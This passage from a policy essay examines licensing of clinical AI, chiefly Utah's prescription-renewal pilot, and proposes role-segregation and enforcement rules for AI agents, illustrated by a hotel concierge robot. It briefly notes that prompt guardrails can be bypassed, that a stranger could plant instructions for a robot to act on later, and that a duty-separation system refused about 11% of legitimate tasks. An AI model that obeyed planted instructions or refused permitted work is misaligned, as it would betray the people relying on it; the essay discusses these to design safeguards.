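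Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises the scheme. An AI system would pass technical tests for each competence and then work under supervision in approved health systems, in a kind of residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would then choose which of these to allow, as it does when granting privileges to a surgeon. Regulators would rerun updated tests every year. They could put a system on probation, require a patch or revoke its licence, and would list the systems they had disciplined in a public database.

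Liability would depend on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, while the developer would become liable for lower-risk functions as the system performed them more independently.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, focuses on systems that work with little or no supervision. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence might then let it take histories and recommend next steps at that clinic, but not prescribe without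 a clinician. The licence would expire after a year or two.

Congress would create a federal office to run this system. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would keep control of scope of practice and supervision. Bergman thinks reviewing a model before release is the wrong check for medicine, because clinical risk depends on how someone deploys it. If a licence covers one model doing one job in one setting, a clinic that stacks another role on the agent needs a wider licence, even if the model is the same.

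Bergman also argues that AI that only assists clinicians cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, so some systems will have to work alone. If that is right, requiring a doctor to check every case would remove much of the benefit. Utah's pilot tries to avoid this by starting with full review and then reducing it.

### What Utah allowed

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI. One of these companies, Doctronic, has run a free health chatbot since 2023 and also sells $39 video visits with doctors. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of its pilot. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, though its heading still says "draft".

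Doctronic is an example of role stacking. Its chatbot had handled more than 14 million conversations before the company proposed letting its AI renew prescriptions, where one bad decision could kill someone. Utah allowed the addition under a waiver that covers only renewals. When a user asks for a renewal, the system must first disclose that it is an AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state, so users learn about the new role before they rely on it.

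The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. The AI approves the renewal if it finds it appropriate, and the pharmacist can see that an AI approved it. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

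| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement sets the first threshold at 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 for each drug on the list. Dinsmore, a law firm, instead describes the threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be much stricter.

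These patient numbers are large enough to reveal frequent mistakes but too small to reliably reveal rare, grave ones. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500, there is a 61% chance that the first 250 patients include no such mistake, and an 8% chance that the first 1,250 include none. The pilot could therefore reach its third phase before any such mistake appears.

### The first results

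In Doctronic's early figures, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, doctors would have rejected or questioned six or seven renewals that the AI recommended. The sample was small, and the company reported the results itself. The agreement requires the reviewers to be licensed doctors but doesn't require them to be independent of Doctronic.

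Not every disagreement is a dangerous error, and Doctronic rated these from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

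A second company, Legion, has its own agreement for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with its AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with its AI but sets no minimum. If both companies calculate the rate the same way, 91% would be below Legion's minimum.

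The two agreements also both cover SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, so the standard for renewing the same pill depends on which company's AI renews it. Ontario avoids this problem for human workers by first defining each controlled act and then deciding who may perform it. Utah negotiates company by company, which lets it tailor the safeguards but makes them uneven.

### The medical board's objection

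On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. Board members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, spot a new drug interaction or notice that the medicine no longer works. Patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment could spend years on outdated treatment. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board.

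The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, that the board's role was only advisory, and that practising specialists had vetted the pilot, which included many of their suggestions. This response is good for the first phase but weaker for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot, because most renewals would then reach patients before any doctor saw them.

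Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether the AI should need a patient's full medical record. The office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But other ways of getting a renewal also rely on limited information. For example, a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, so requiring a full record could shut out many of the people the service is meant to help. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records and recording the reason when they decline.

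The office argued, among other things, that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. That is doubtful, since the same memo mentions metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as drugs for which recent laboratory results are useful. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Experts had checked the list before launch and missed these problems, which supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

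In the memo, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It wanted the company to remove that clause and a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. Utah had waived licensing rules for the pilot, but not patients' right to sue.

Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that by November the pilot was still in the phase where a licensed practitioner authorises every request. It is unclear whether this was because few patients had used it or because the state was being cautious.

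Utah has expanded the programme anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the programme now extends to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the state has brought in outside evaluators. News reports conflict on whether a doctor will review every acne case. This matters because choosing a first treatment is harder than continuing an old one, and in England the safety concerns about physician associates mostly involved diagnosis and first treatment.

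### Utah's draft law

On 24 November, Utah published a draft law that would replace some of this case-by-case bargaining with general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of clinical AI.

| Class | What the AI does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but a clinician decides | Anywhere, subject to general rules |
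| Directive | Acts under an approved written protocol before a clinician reviews it | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

The classes depend on what counts as meaningful review. A licensed clinician must assess the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft rules out five substitutes:

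- Checking only a sample of outputs.
- Looking at an output only once the patient already has it.
- Making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, without judging the advice itself.
- Sending outputs through by default and relying on the clinician to step in.
- Giving the job to a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each case.

By this standard, only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot has meaningful review. The last item on the list is the most useful for role stacking because it means a system's class can change without any change to the software. If a hospital doubles the number of AI suggestions that each doctor must approve, an assistive system could become an autonomous one. A deployer couldn't satisfy the law by paying someone to approve suggestions without reviewing them. To enforce this, though, the state would need to know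 how long doctors spend on each case and how long an adequate review takes.

For systems that act before a clinician reviews their actions, Utah's draft would treat anyone who controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the right or practical ability to deploy the system, change its settings, limit it or switch it off. Each could be liable for a patient's full damages. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a deployer that repurposes a system takes over the role of provider from the company that supplied it. Utah's approach gives both developers and deployers a reason to worry about a new use, though a developer might be liable for a hospital's choice that it knew nothing about.

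The threat of lawsuits could also weaken the review that the draft depends on. Nonalgorithmic cites an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the bleed. A doctor who expects juries to react like this has a reason to approve whatever the AI recommends. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the 73% to 49%, so publishing error rates might help.

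### A licence that is hard to narrow

The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Austin, Texas, wants states to move faster. Its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would make a company operating clinical AI a new type of health care provider. Whether the company needs a licence would depend on how independently the AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is.

| What the AI does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical conditions | Critical or time-sensitive conditions |
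|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Advises | No licence | No licence | Licence, if people rely on it instead of their own judgement |
| Acts under supervision | Licence only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | Licence | Licence |
| Acts alone | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Utah's three classes depend only on the AI's autonomy, whereas this scheme also depends on the patient's condition. Including the patient's condition fits the evidence from emergency departments, where the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians was widest for the most complex and severe cases.

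Licences would start with a two-year provisional period, during which the regulator could restrict the AI to certain places, conditions or numbers of patients. But the limits on places and numbers would not apply to patients whose doctor confirms that they have a severe condition, are dying or can't see a suitable clinician in time. These patients have the most to gain from quick access, but many are also the hardest to treat, so the AI could be handling its most difficult cases while its licence was still provisional.

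The model law also makes it hard to add limits later. A general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board, so four members could block it. Four of the nine seats are for experts in fields such as health technology, AI and ethics. The regulator would have to show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. Meanwhile, if an application is still undecided after 90 days, or 120 in some cases, the company would automatically get a temporary licence if it swore that it met the minimum requirements.

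Cicero's reason is that established professions use safety rules to keep out competitors. This is sometimes true, as the doctors' campaign against midwives showed. But evidence of rare harm comes slowly, so a regulator that must wait for substantial evidence will sometimes act only after patients have died. It could still suspend or restrict an individual company, which would reduce the danger but not remove it. A flaw shared by several companies' systems would be harder to deal with.

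The proposal has reached ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, which has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* for discussion. Doctors have started to organise against the idea. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association names Cicero's work and calls for model legislation declaring that AI will not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care.

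### States that bar a role or a title

Some states have barred AI from a role instead of licensing it for that role. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The law bans these functions for every AI agent, regardless of its test scores or safety record.

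California's approach is closer to title protection. A law in force since January 2026 forbids AI companies from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The AI can still give the advice. As with the naturopaths in Ontario, the law aims only to stop people being misled about who is treating them.

Both laws are simpler to apply than a licence, because no regulator has to judge how good the AI is. But it is hard to define what they cover, because a general-purpose chatbot that comforts a grieving user every night may be doing much of a therapist's job even if no one advertised it as therapy. The ban could also deprive people of help if good AI therapy turns out to be better than the long wait many of them face now.

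More such laws are likely. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July. States' authority to license AI at all is also disputed. Penn LDI published an argument that Doctronic's system meets the federal definition of a medical device, while Utah and the company say that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate.

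### Do examinations predict conduct?

The exam requirement is probably the weakest part of the licensing proposals. AI models have had passing scores on US medical licensing questions since 2023, so requiring them to match the median human candidate would exclude few models that anyone now wants to deploy. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, while a patient renewing a blood thinner may not mention the painkiller they started last week unless the AI asks.

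How much an agent knows is also a poor predictor of whether it will stay within its role, as Venkatesh's AI tutor showed. A licensing exam could test this directly with simulated patients who beg for a higher dose or insist that their doctor has already approved it. The standard medical exams were not designed to test this kind of conduct.

Supervised practice is a better test because it uses real patients in the setting where the AI will work. Bergman draws the same lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. A seller's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients, so each hospital should check for itself. Someone still has to decide what is good enough. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a sepsis tool, and told Tanner's audience that nobody knows.

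### What happens when the model changes?

Doctronic's agreement anticipates that the AI will be updated regularly and trained on clinical outcomes. But it doesn't require the company to return to full review after an update, so the AI that treats patients in the third phase may be a different version from the one that passed the first two.

Monthly sampling would catch some problems, but slowly. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes it to make ten dangerous mistakes. If doctors review 10% of renewals, their sample has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten. If they review 5%, the chance is 60%. They would also find the mistakes only after the patients had received the drugs.

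The other schemes only partly solve this. Bressman and colleagues would rerun the tests every year, but a provider may change its model several times between tests. Utah's draft law would make hospitals record which version of each tool they run, which helps investigators after an accident but doesn't prevent one. Cicero's model law would make companies keep a copy of every version for two years, but it exempts components that the company can't access. The example it gives is general-purpose language models, which are the component most likely to change without the company's knowledge.

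A better rule would tie retesting to each update. Before an update went live, the provider could run the new version on thousands of stored cases and have doctors examine those in which its decision differed from the old version's. This would be far cheaper than retraining a human, and it would let doctors focus on the decisions that had changed. It would miss situations that the stored cases didn't include, so a short return to full review would make sense after a major update.

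### Would one licence say anything about a second role?

Doctronic's own evidence suggests caution. To support its proposal to renew prescriptions, the company cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care involves new, short-term problems, while renewals mostly involve chronic disease, and the state warned in its May memo against treating the two as interchangeable. When the AI began handling renewals, physicians agreed with 91% of its approvals. The 99.2% and 91% figures aren't strictly comparable, but the urgent-care figure would have been a misleading forecast of how often physicians agreed with the AI on renewals.

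Some skills should carry over from one role to another. An AI that reliably checks a patient's identity and hands difficult cases to a doctor will probably do both in its next role. A regulator could give credit for those skills and test only the new judgement that the role requires, much as a doctor who changes specialty doesn't repeat medical school. The regulator should be slower to give credit for a low error rate, because that depends on which decisions the AI has been making.

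A licence for the second role would not show that one agent should hold both. Most of these schemes don't address that question, but Cicero's model law does in one respect. It would ban advertising and sponsored results during a consultation, however good the AI was at medicine, because an agent that sells to patients has a reason to treat them badly. In effect, this bars an AI from being both clinician and advertiser. But the law would let the AI recommend a pharmacy that its operator owns, if the choice had a verifiable advantage for the patient and the company disclosed the connection. Utah's agreement likewise forbids Doctronic from using patients' data for advertising, but lets it both renew prescriptions and sell visits to its doctors.

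## What would a role-segregation rule say, and how could it be enforced?

A role-segregation rule could reserve certain dangerous acts, forbid an agent from holding certain pairs of roles, or require a credential for each role. Such a rule would be easier to write than to enforce. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a concierge and a guard that run on the same model count as one agent. They would also have to give part of the control to someone other than the deployer, because most security measures for agents protect the deployer from the agent, while this rule must also restrain the deployer.

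### Three possible regimes

The regimes in this table are constructions from the evidence on human licensing, computer security and medical AI. None of them is existing law.

| Regime | What the rule would require | What it would mean for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved acts | No agent may perform a listed act without authorisation | The concierge may do anything that is not on the list |
| Incompatible roles | No agent may hold both roles in a listed pair | The concierge can never become a guard, however well it performs |
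| Credentials and privileging | An agent needs a credential for each role, and the deployer must approve each act on its premises | The concierge can become a guard if it passes the test and the hotel approves |

A list of reserved acts would work like Ontario's controlled acts and apply regardless of an agent's job title. The list might include holding or striking a person, preventing someone from leaving, releasing an irritant such as pepper spray, and changing the dose of a prescribed drug. If an owner added tasks to an agent one at a time, the rule would apply once the owner added a listed act, even if the previous ten additions were harmless.

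If the rule lists acts, each entry should describe the harm. "Preventing a person from leaving" is a better entry than "locking a door", because an AI concierge may lock the luggage room every evening. A list of acts would still not cover the concierge starting to watch guests for hotel security, which injures nobody but changes what guests can safely tell it.

A table of incompatible roles would list pairs that are objectionable no matter how good the agent is. The case for including some pairs is much stronger than for others.

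| Pair of roles | Why one agent should not hold both | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Handling guests' property and investigating its loss | The agent would check its own work | Strong |
| Using force and deciding whether the force was justified | The agent would check its own work | Strong |
| Advising patients and advertising to them | Bad advice could earn money | Plausible, but weakly tested |
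| Serving guests and detaining people | Guests confide in the agent, and strangers can give it requests | Moderate, with little direct evidence |
| Carrying bags and giving directions | No obvious conflict | None |

The credential regime copies how hospitals appoint surgeons. A recognised body would test one version of an agent, with a fixed set of tools, for one role. The hotel would then decide which acts to allow in its building. A court could hold the hotel liable for failing to check, as happened to Misericordia hospital. The credential could also state how much human review an act needs, as Utah's draft classes of clinical AI do.

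*Distributional AI Safety* (2025) proposes something similar for online markets in which AI agents deal with each other. Each agent would register roles such as "data analyst", and the market's software would give it access only to the tools and data for those roles. In high-stakes fields, only certified agents could request actions. A market can enforce this because every request passes through its software. The movements of a robot in a hotel lobby don't, so one with strong arms can grab someone whether or not it is registered as a guard.

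A law could combine all three regimes. The list of reserved acts would determine when an agent needs a credential, and the table would cover the few pairs of roles that no credential could make acceptable.

### The rule in formal terms

Computer security already has a precise version of the ban on incompatible roles. It comes from role-based access control, in which a system attaches permissions to roles and then assigns people to the roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, express a separation rule as a set C of conflicting roles and a limit n, which must be at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from C. If R(a) is the set of roles that agent a holds, the same rule for agents is:

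|R(a) ∩ C| < n, for every agent a

Suppose C contains luggage handler, guard and theft investigator. With n = 2, an agent can hold only one of these roles. With n = 3, it can hold any two, which is too loose because an agent could investigate the loss of bags it had carried. A hotel that wants one robot to carry bags and guard the door, but never to investigate, needs two rules with n = 2, one covering luggage handler and investigator and the other covering guard and investigator.

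The formula can fail if other roles carry the same powers as the forbidden one. Kuhn (1997) analysed this problem in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*. In the hotel, suppose a guard can lock doors and grip people, and the concierge is barred from being a guard. The owner makes the concierge a fire warden, who can lock doors, and a mobility assistant, who can grip people to steady them. The concierge now has every power of a guard without holding that role.

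Under Kuhn's solution, when two roles conflict, no other role may include any power that belongs to either. He proved that this rule, together with a ban on holding both roles, stops any one person from completing a sensitive task alone. The rule would be less convenient for the hotel, because its fire warden could no longer lock doors. Kuhn also proved that a system which separates any two roles cannot have a usable "root" role that contains every other role. A hotel that let its concierge log in as the system administrator would therefore have no real separation, regardless of its written policy.

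Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, distinguish the goal of requiring at least two people for a sensitive task from one way to achieve it, a ban on holding two roles. If the owner puts all of a guard's permissions into a new role called "guest experience", the concierge holds only one role and complies with the ban, but the goal is not met. A statute should therefore define the forbidden combination by what the agent can do, and use role names only as shorthand.

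Li and colleagues also proved that checking whether a set of role bans achieves its goal is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A hotel with a dozen roles could still be checked quickly, and standard software handles many larger cases well. But a regulator could not count on quickly checking a company with thousands of roles and agents.

### Holding both roles or using both at once

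The modern treatment of separation of duties in computing draws heavily on Clark and Wilson (1987), who studied how businesses control fraud and error. In their example, which Li and colleagues retell, a business buys goods in four steps, from placing the order to authorising payment, and the person who orders must not also authorise the payment. Clark and Wilson reasoned that businesses divide a task among different people because a computer normally cannot check whether its records match the physical world. A robot has sensors, but if it restrains a guest and writes the only report, the hotel likewise cannot check whether the report matches what happened.

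Kuhn's strict form of exclusion, static separation, bars anyone from holding two conflicting roles. His weak form lets a person hold both but not use them at the same time. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who is also a supervisor. Because supervisors approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, the cashier must close the drawer and give up the cashier role before acting as a supervisor.

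The strict form of the rule would bar the hotel from ever giving its concierge robot a guard's permissions. The weak form would let the robot carry bags until midnight and then work as a guard. The hotel wouldn't have to buy another robot, and the night-time software could ignore requests from guests. But the robot would still have access at night to what guests told it earlier, unless the hotel blocked that access. A stranger could also plant an instruction during the day for the robot to follow at night.

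The weak form also lets agents check their own work. Li and colleagues describe a user who orders goods, loses the permission to order, gains the permission to pay, and then pays for his own order. He never holds both permissions at once. The concierge could likewise lose a suitcase and later investigate the loss in a different role. Li and colleagues therefore treat the weak form as a version of least privilege rather than separation of duties.

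A better rule for checks applies to each case instead of each shift. Whoever handled a suitcase may not investigate its loss, but may investigate the loss of other suitcases. This is more flexible than the strict form, though it depends on an accurate record of who did what. For organisations too small to divide the work, Kuhn suggests the weak form with an audit afterwards. A guesthouse with one robot might do this, if a human carries out the audit.

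### What counts as one agent?

Every version of the rule depends on being able to count agents. Ferraiolo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by defining a user as a human being and, for simplicity, leaving out intelligent autonomous agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things an agent's identity may mean: the trained model, the agent with its particular instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or company has delegated to it. For a robot, identity may also mean its body.

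Suppose the hotel runs a concierge robot and a guard robot on the same model, or uses one robot for both jobs. Whether either arrangement breaks the rule depends on what counts as one agent.

| What counts as one agent | Two robots on the same model | One robot with both jobs | How an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | One agent | One agent | Retrain the model slightly and give it a new name |
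| The running instance | Two agents | Two agents, if the software restarts between jobs | Restart the software |
| The robot body | Two agents | One agent | Let two bodies share a memory |
| The operator's account | One agent, if both robots use the hotel's account | One agent, if it uses one account | Open another account |

Treating every copy of a model as one agent would be drastic, because a model that carried bags in Leeds could not guard a warehouse in Lima, and a popular model could hold only one sensitive role anywhere. Treating each running instance as a separate agent would achieve almost nothing, because restarting the software creates a new instance. Treating each robot body as one agent would match what guests see and cover the original concierge, but it would miss software that has no body of its own, such as a clinic's booking system.

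Accounts are easy to check, but organisations often manage them badly. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If both hotel robots share an access key, the door's records show that the hotel locked it, but not which robot did.

The purpose of the separation is a better guide than any of these definitions. If the worry is that guests confide in the concierge, it matters whether the two robots share a memory. If the worry is that strangers could manipulate the guard, it matters whether a request made in the lobby can reach it. When one machine checks another's conduct, they should probably run different models, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. A workable rule might therefore treat two machines as one agent if they share a memory or if either can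 give the other orders, and require a different model when one checks the other.

Even this definition may be too loose. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. For example, one agent may be unable to open a file but able to approve another agent's request to open it. Parisel assumes that if two agents can communicate, either may influence the other, because even a reply can carry instructions. If every such link made two agents count as one, the rule would bar a concierge agent from telling a guard agent anything. Parisel avoids this by having the organisation set a threshold for how much damage the connected powers could do. The model screens for risky arrangements but does not show that any influence has occurred.

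Enforcement also requires detecting changes to an agent that should end its approval. For this, a credential could record a digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its list of tools, along with the robot's serial number. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish, cannot prove that a deployed model is the one described. A fingerprint could help verify the match, but it could not show what the agent will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

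### A draft rule for the concierge

A hotel version of the rule might read as follows:

- The concierge may watch for danger, warn people and call for human help.
- It may not use force on people against their will or prevent anyone from leaving. Another agent may do so only if it holds a credential for that act and the hotel has approved the act for that place.
- Two machines count as one agent if they share a memory or if either can give the other orders. A machine that investigates another's conduct must run on a different model.
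- If someone's life is in danger and no human can act in time, the concierge may shield a person, or move someone who cannot reach safety alone. It must call for help immediately, and the hotel must report the event within 72 hours.

**Calling a human guard.** The robot concierge sees a man try six doors in a row and calls the guard. The draft rule allows this, and so would a list of reserved acts. A credential regime modeled on the UK's rules for human guards might require a credential even for this, because it would count watching for intruders as guarding. The hotel should have the robot report what it saw, "a man has tried six doors", rather than a verdict such as "intruder", so that the guard is more likely to make an independent judgment.

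Whether the robot concierge may lock a door depends on whether people can still get out. It may lock the luggage room, and it may lock the front door at midnight if anyone inside can open it by pushing a bar. It may not lock a suspected thief in the lobby. The push bar is a better safeguard than instructing the robot not to trap people, because the bar works even if the robot misjudges the situation or someone deceives it.

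Locking people out can also be dangerous. A woman running from an attacker might reach the entrance just as the concierge locks it. The draft doesn't forbid this, since the concierge isn't preventing her from leaving. The hotel could install an intercom that connects to a human or build a small outer lobby that anyone can enter, but no short rule will cover every such case.

Suppose a man runs for the exit with a guest's laptop, and the hotel's owner orders the robot concierge to restrain him. The draft rule forbids this, even if the robot would pass every test for guards. A rule that only required credentials would let a qualified concierge restrain him. Under the draft rule, the thief may escape, and the hotel has to accept that loss or pay for another kind of protection.

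The hotel could instead buy a separate guard robot with the necessary credential. The guard may ask the concierge whether the man is a guest and which room he has, because a question is not an order. But if the guard restrains everyone the concierge reports, the concierge is in effect giving the orders. Inspectors would therefore need to check how often the guard declines to restrain someone the concierge reports, as well as how the two robots are connected.

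In an emergency with no human nearby to help, the draft lets the concierge drag an unconscious guest out of a corridor filling with smoke, although this involves moving a person without consent. If one guest attacks another with a knife, the concierge may stand between them, shout and call the police, but it may not pin the attacker down.

Some people would find that last limit cruel, because holding the attacker might save the victim. The case against a wider exception is that the robot would use force when nobody could correct it. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is a real attack, and that the robot mistakes one harmless encounter in 10,000 for an attack. For every real attack, it would respond to about ten false emergencies, such as friends play-fighting or a couple rehearsing a scene. Standing between those people would be embarrassing, but pinning them down could injure them. A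 much lower error rate would make the wider exception easier to defend.

An owner could also come to rely on the exception, so the draft should limit it to sudden or unexpected events, as the UK's rules for guards do. For example, a hotel whose concierge shields someone from drunk guests every Saturday needs a proper guard.

### Means of enforcement

Enforcement methods range from preventing violations to punishing them. Each relies on a different person to check compliance, and each has a weakness that a determined owner could exploit.

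| Means | Who checks | Main cost | How an owner could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The provider's or lock maker's software | Refused tasks and delays | Run a downloaded model without the limits |
| Hardware locks | Safety assessors, before sale | A less capable robot | Modify the hardware |
| Registration | A regulator or an independent registry | Fees and paperwork | Register a harmless role, or do not register |
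| Purchasing conditions | The buyer | Fewer suppliers to choose from | Buy second-hand, or change the robot after delivery |
| Inspection and logs | Inspectors | Salaries, storage and some loss of privacy | Keep incomplete logs |
| Incident reports | A regulator, using hospital and police records | Staff time | Record an injury as a fall |
| Insurance | The insurer | Premiums | Misdescribe the robot's work |
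| Penalties | Regulators and courts | Investigations and legal fees | Dissolve the company, or rely on a state exemption |

### Permission limits and hardware locks

A written instruction to the agent is the weakest limit. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that guardrails in a prompt cannot reliably stop an attacker from redirecting an agent that has powerful tools. They would have the surrounding system enforce the limits, so that permissions can expire and can only narrow when one agent passes them to another. The concierge robot might control the luggage entrance for ten minutes during a delivery, but be unable to give any other robot control of the front door.

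The system should also check each act when the agent attempts it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority from the human user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. The check must establish that the right person authorised this particular act, which a valid access key alone does not show. In the hotel, the concierge would have to send a request to the lock's controller to close a door, and the controller would check who made the request, for what task, and whether anyone could still leave.

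Permissions that are individually harmless but dangerous together are harder to control, and an owner can create such a combination by adding permissions one at a time. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on accumulated permissions among the main unsolved problems. A partial solution is to check everything the concierge can do against the list of reserved acts each time the owner adds a permission, instead of judging the new permission alone.

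Software can fit an AI agent's permissions to each task more closely than an employer can fit an employee's. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that organisations give people permissions for a whole role because nobody can revise them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. If the agent receives only the access keys for that task, it cannot misuse any others, however capable it is.

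Least privilege does not restrict which tasks the owner assigns, so the deployer needs limits too. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents with a built-in rule that an agent can grant powers to agents it creates but never to itself. This would have stopped a shopkeeping agent from giving itself a security role, but it would not stop the shop's owner from giving it one. Most of the other separations the system supports are optional. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which control which permissions someone may pass on. A robot's maker could use these to let the owner add hospitality tasks but not guarding, which would need separate approval.

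Such checks also block some legitimate work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that a system that separated agents' duties refused about 11% of legitimate tasks. A hotel could limit the disruption by applying the strictest checks only to reserved acts, so that false refusals would rarely delay routine work such as handling luggage.

Hardware limits are harder to change than software limits, but they do not fully separate the roles. An arm strong enough to lift a 30 kg suitcase, which takes about 300 newtons, can also restrain a person. A maker could cap the force whenever sensors detect skin or clothing, but that cap would depend on software. It is easier to keep the concierge from controlling doors, by giving it no electronic connection to the locks. An owner could add one, but would have to do so deliberately, and could not easily claim afterwards that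 the function had been added without their knowledge.

These measures may not bind an owner who runs a downloaded model on an unregulated robot. Enforcement then depends on finding the robot and holding its owner responsible.

### Registration and purchasing conditions

A register would record who is responsible for each agent and which roles it may perform. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that links every AI agent, including robots, to at least one identified legal person. It argues that existing technical systems can show that an agent exists and has access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Under the proposal, organisations would deal only with registered agents, and revoking an agent's registration would end its authority to act.

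The same proposal acknowledges that some people will remain outside the system. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have staff using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. If so, a register would miss many agents even at companies that meant to comply. The problem is smaller for robots, because a humanoid in a hotel lobby is hard to hide. An inspector could scan its serial number and check whether the hotel had registered it as a concierge or a guard.

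False descriptions are a harder problem, because an owner could register a guard as a "guest flow assistant". That title is too vague for an inspector to check, so the register should list the agent's role and also its powers, such as control of exits, which an inspector could test.

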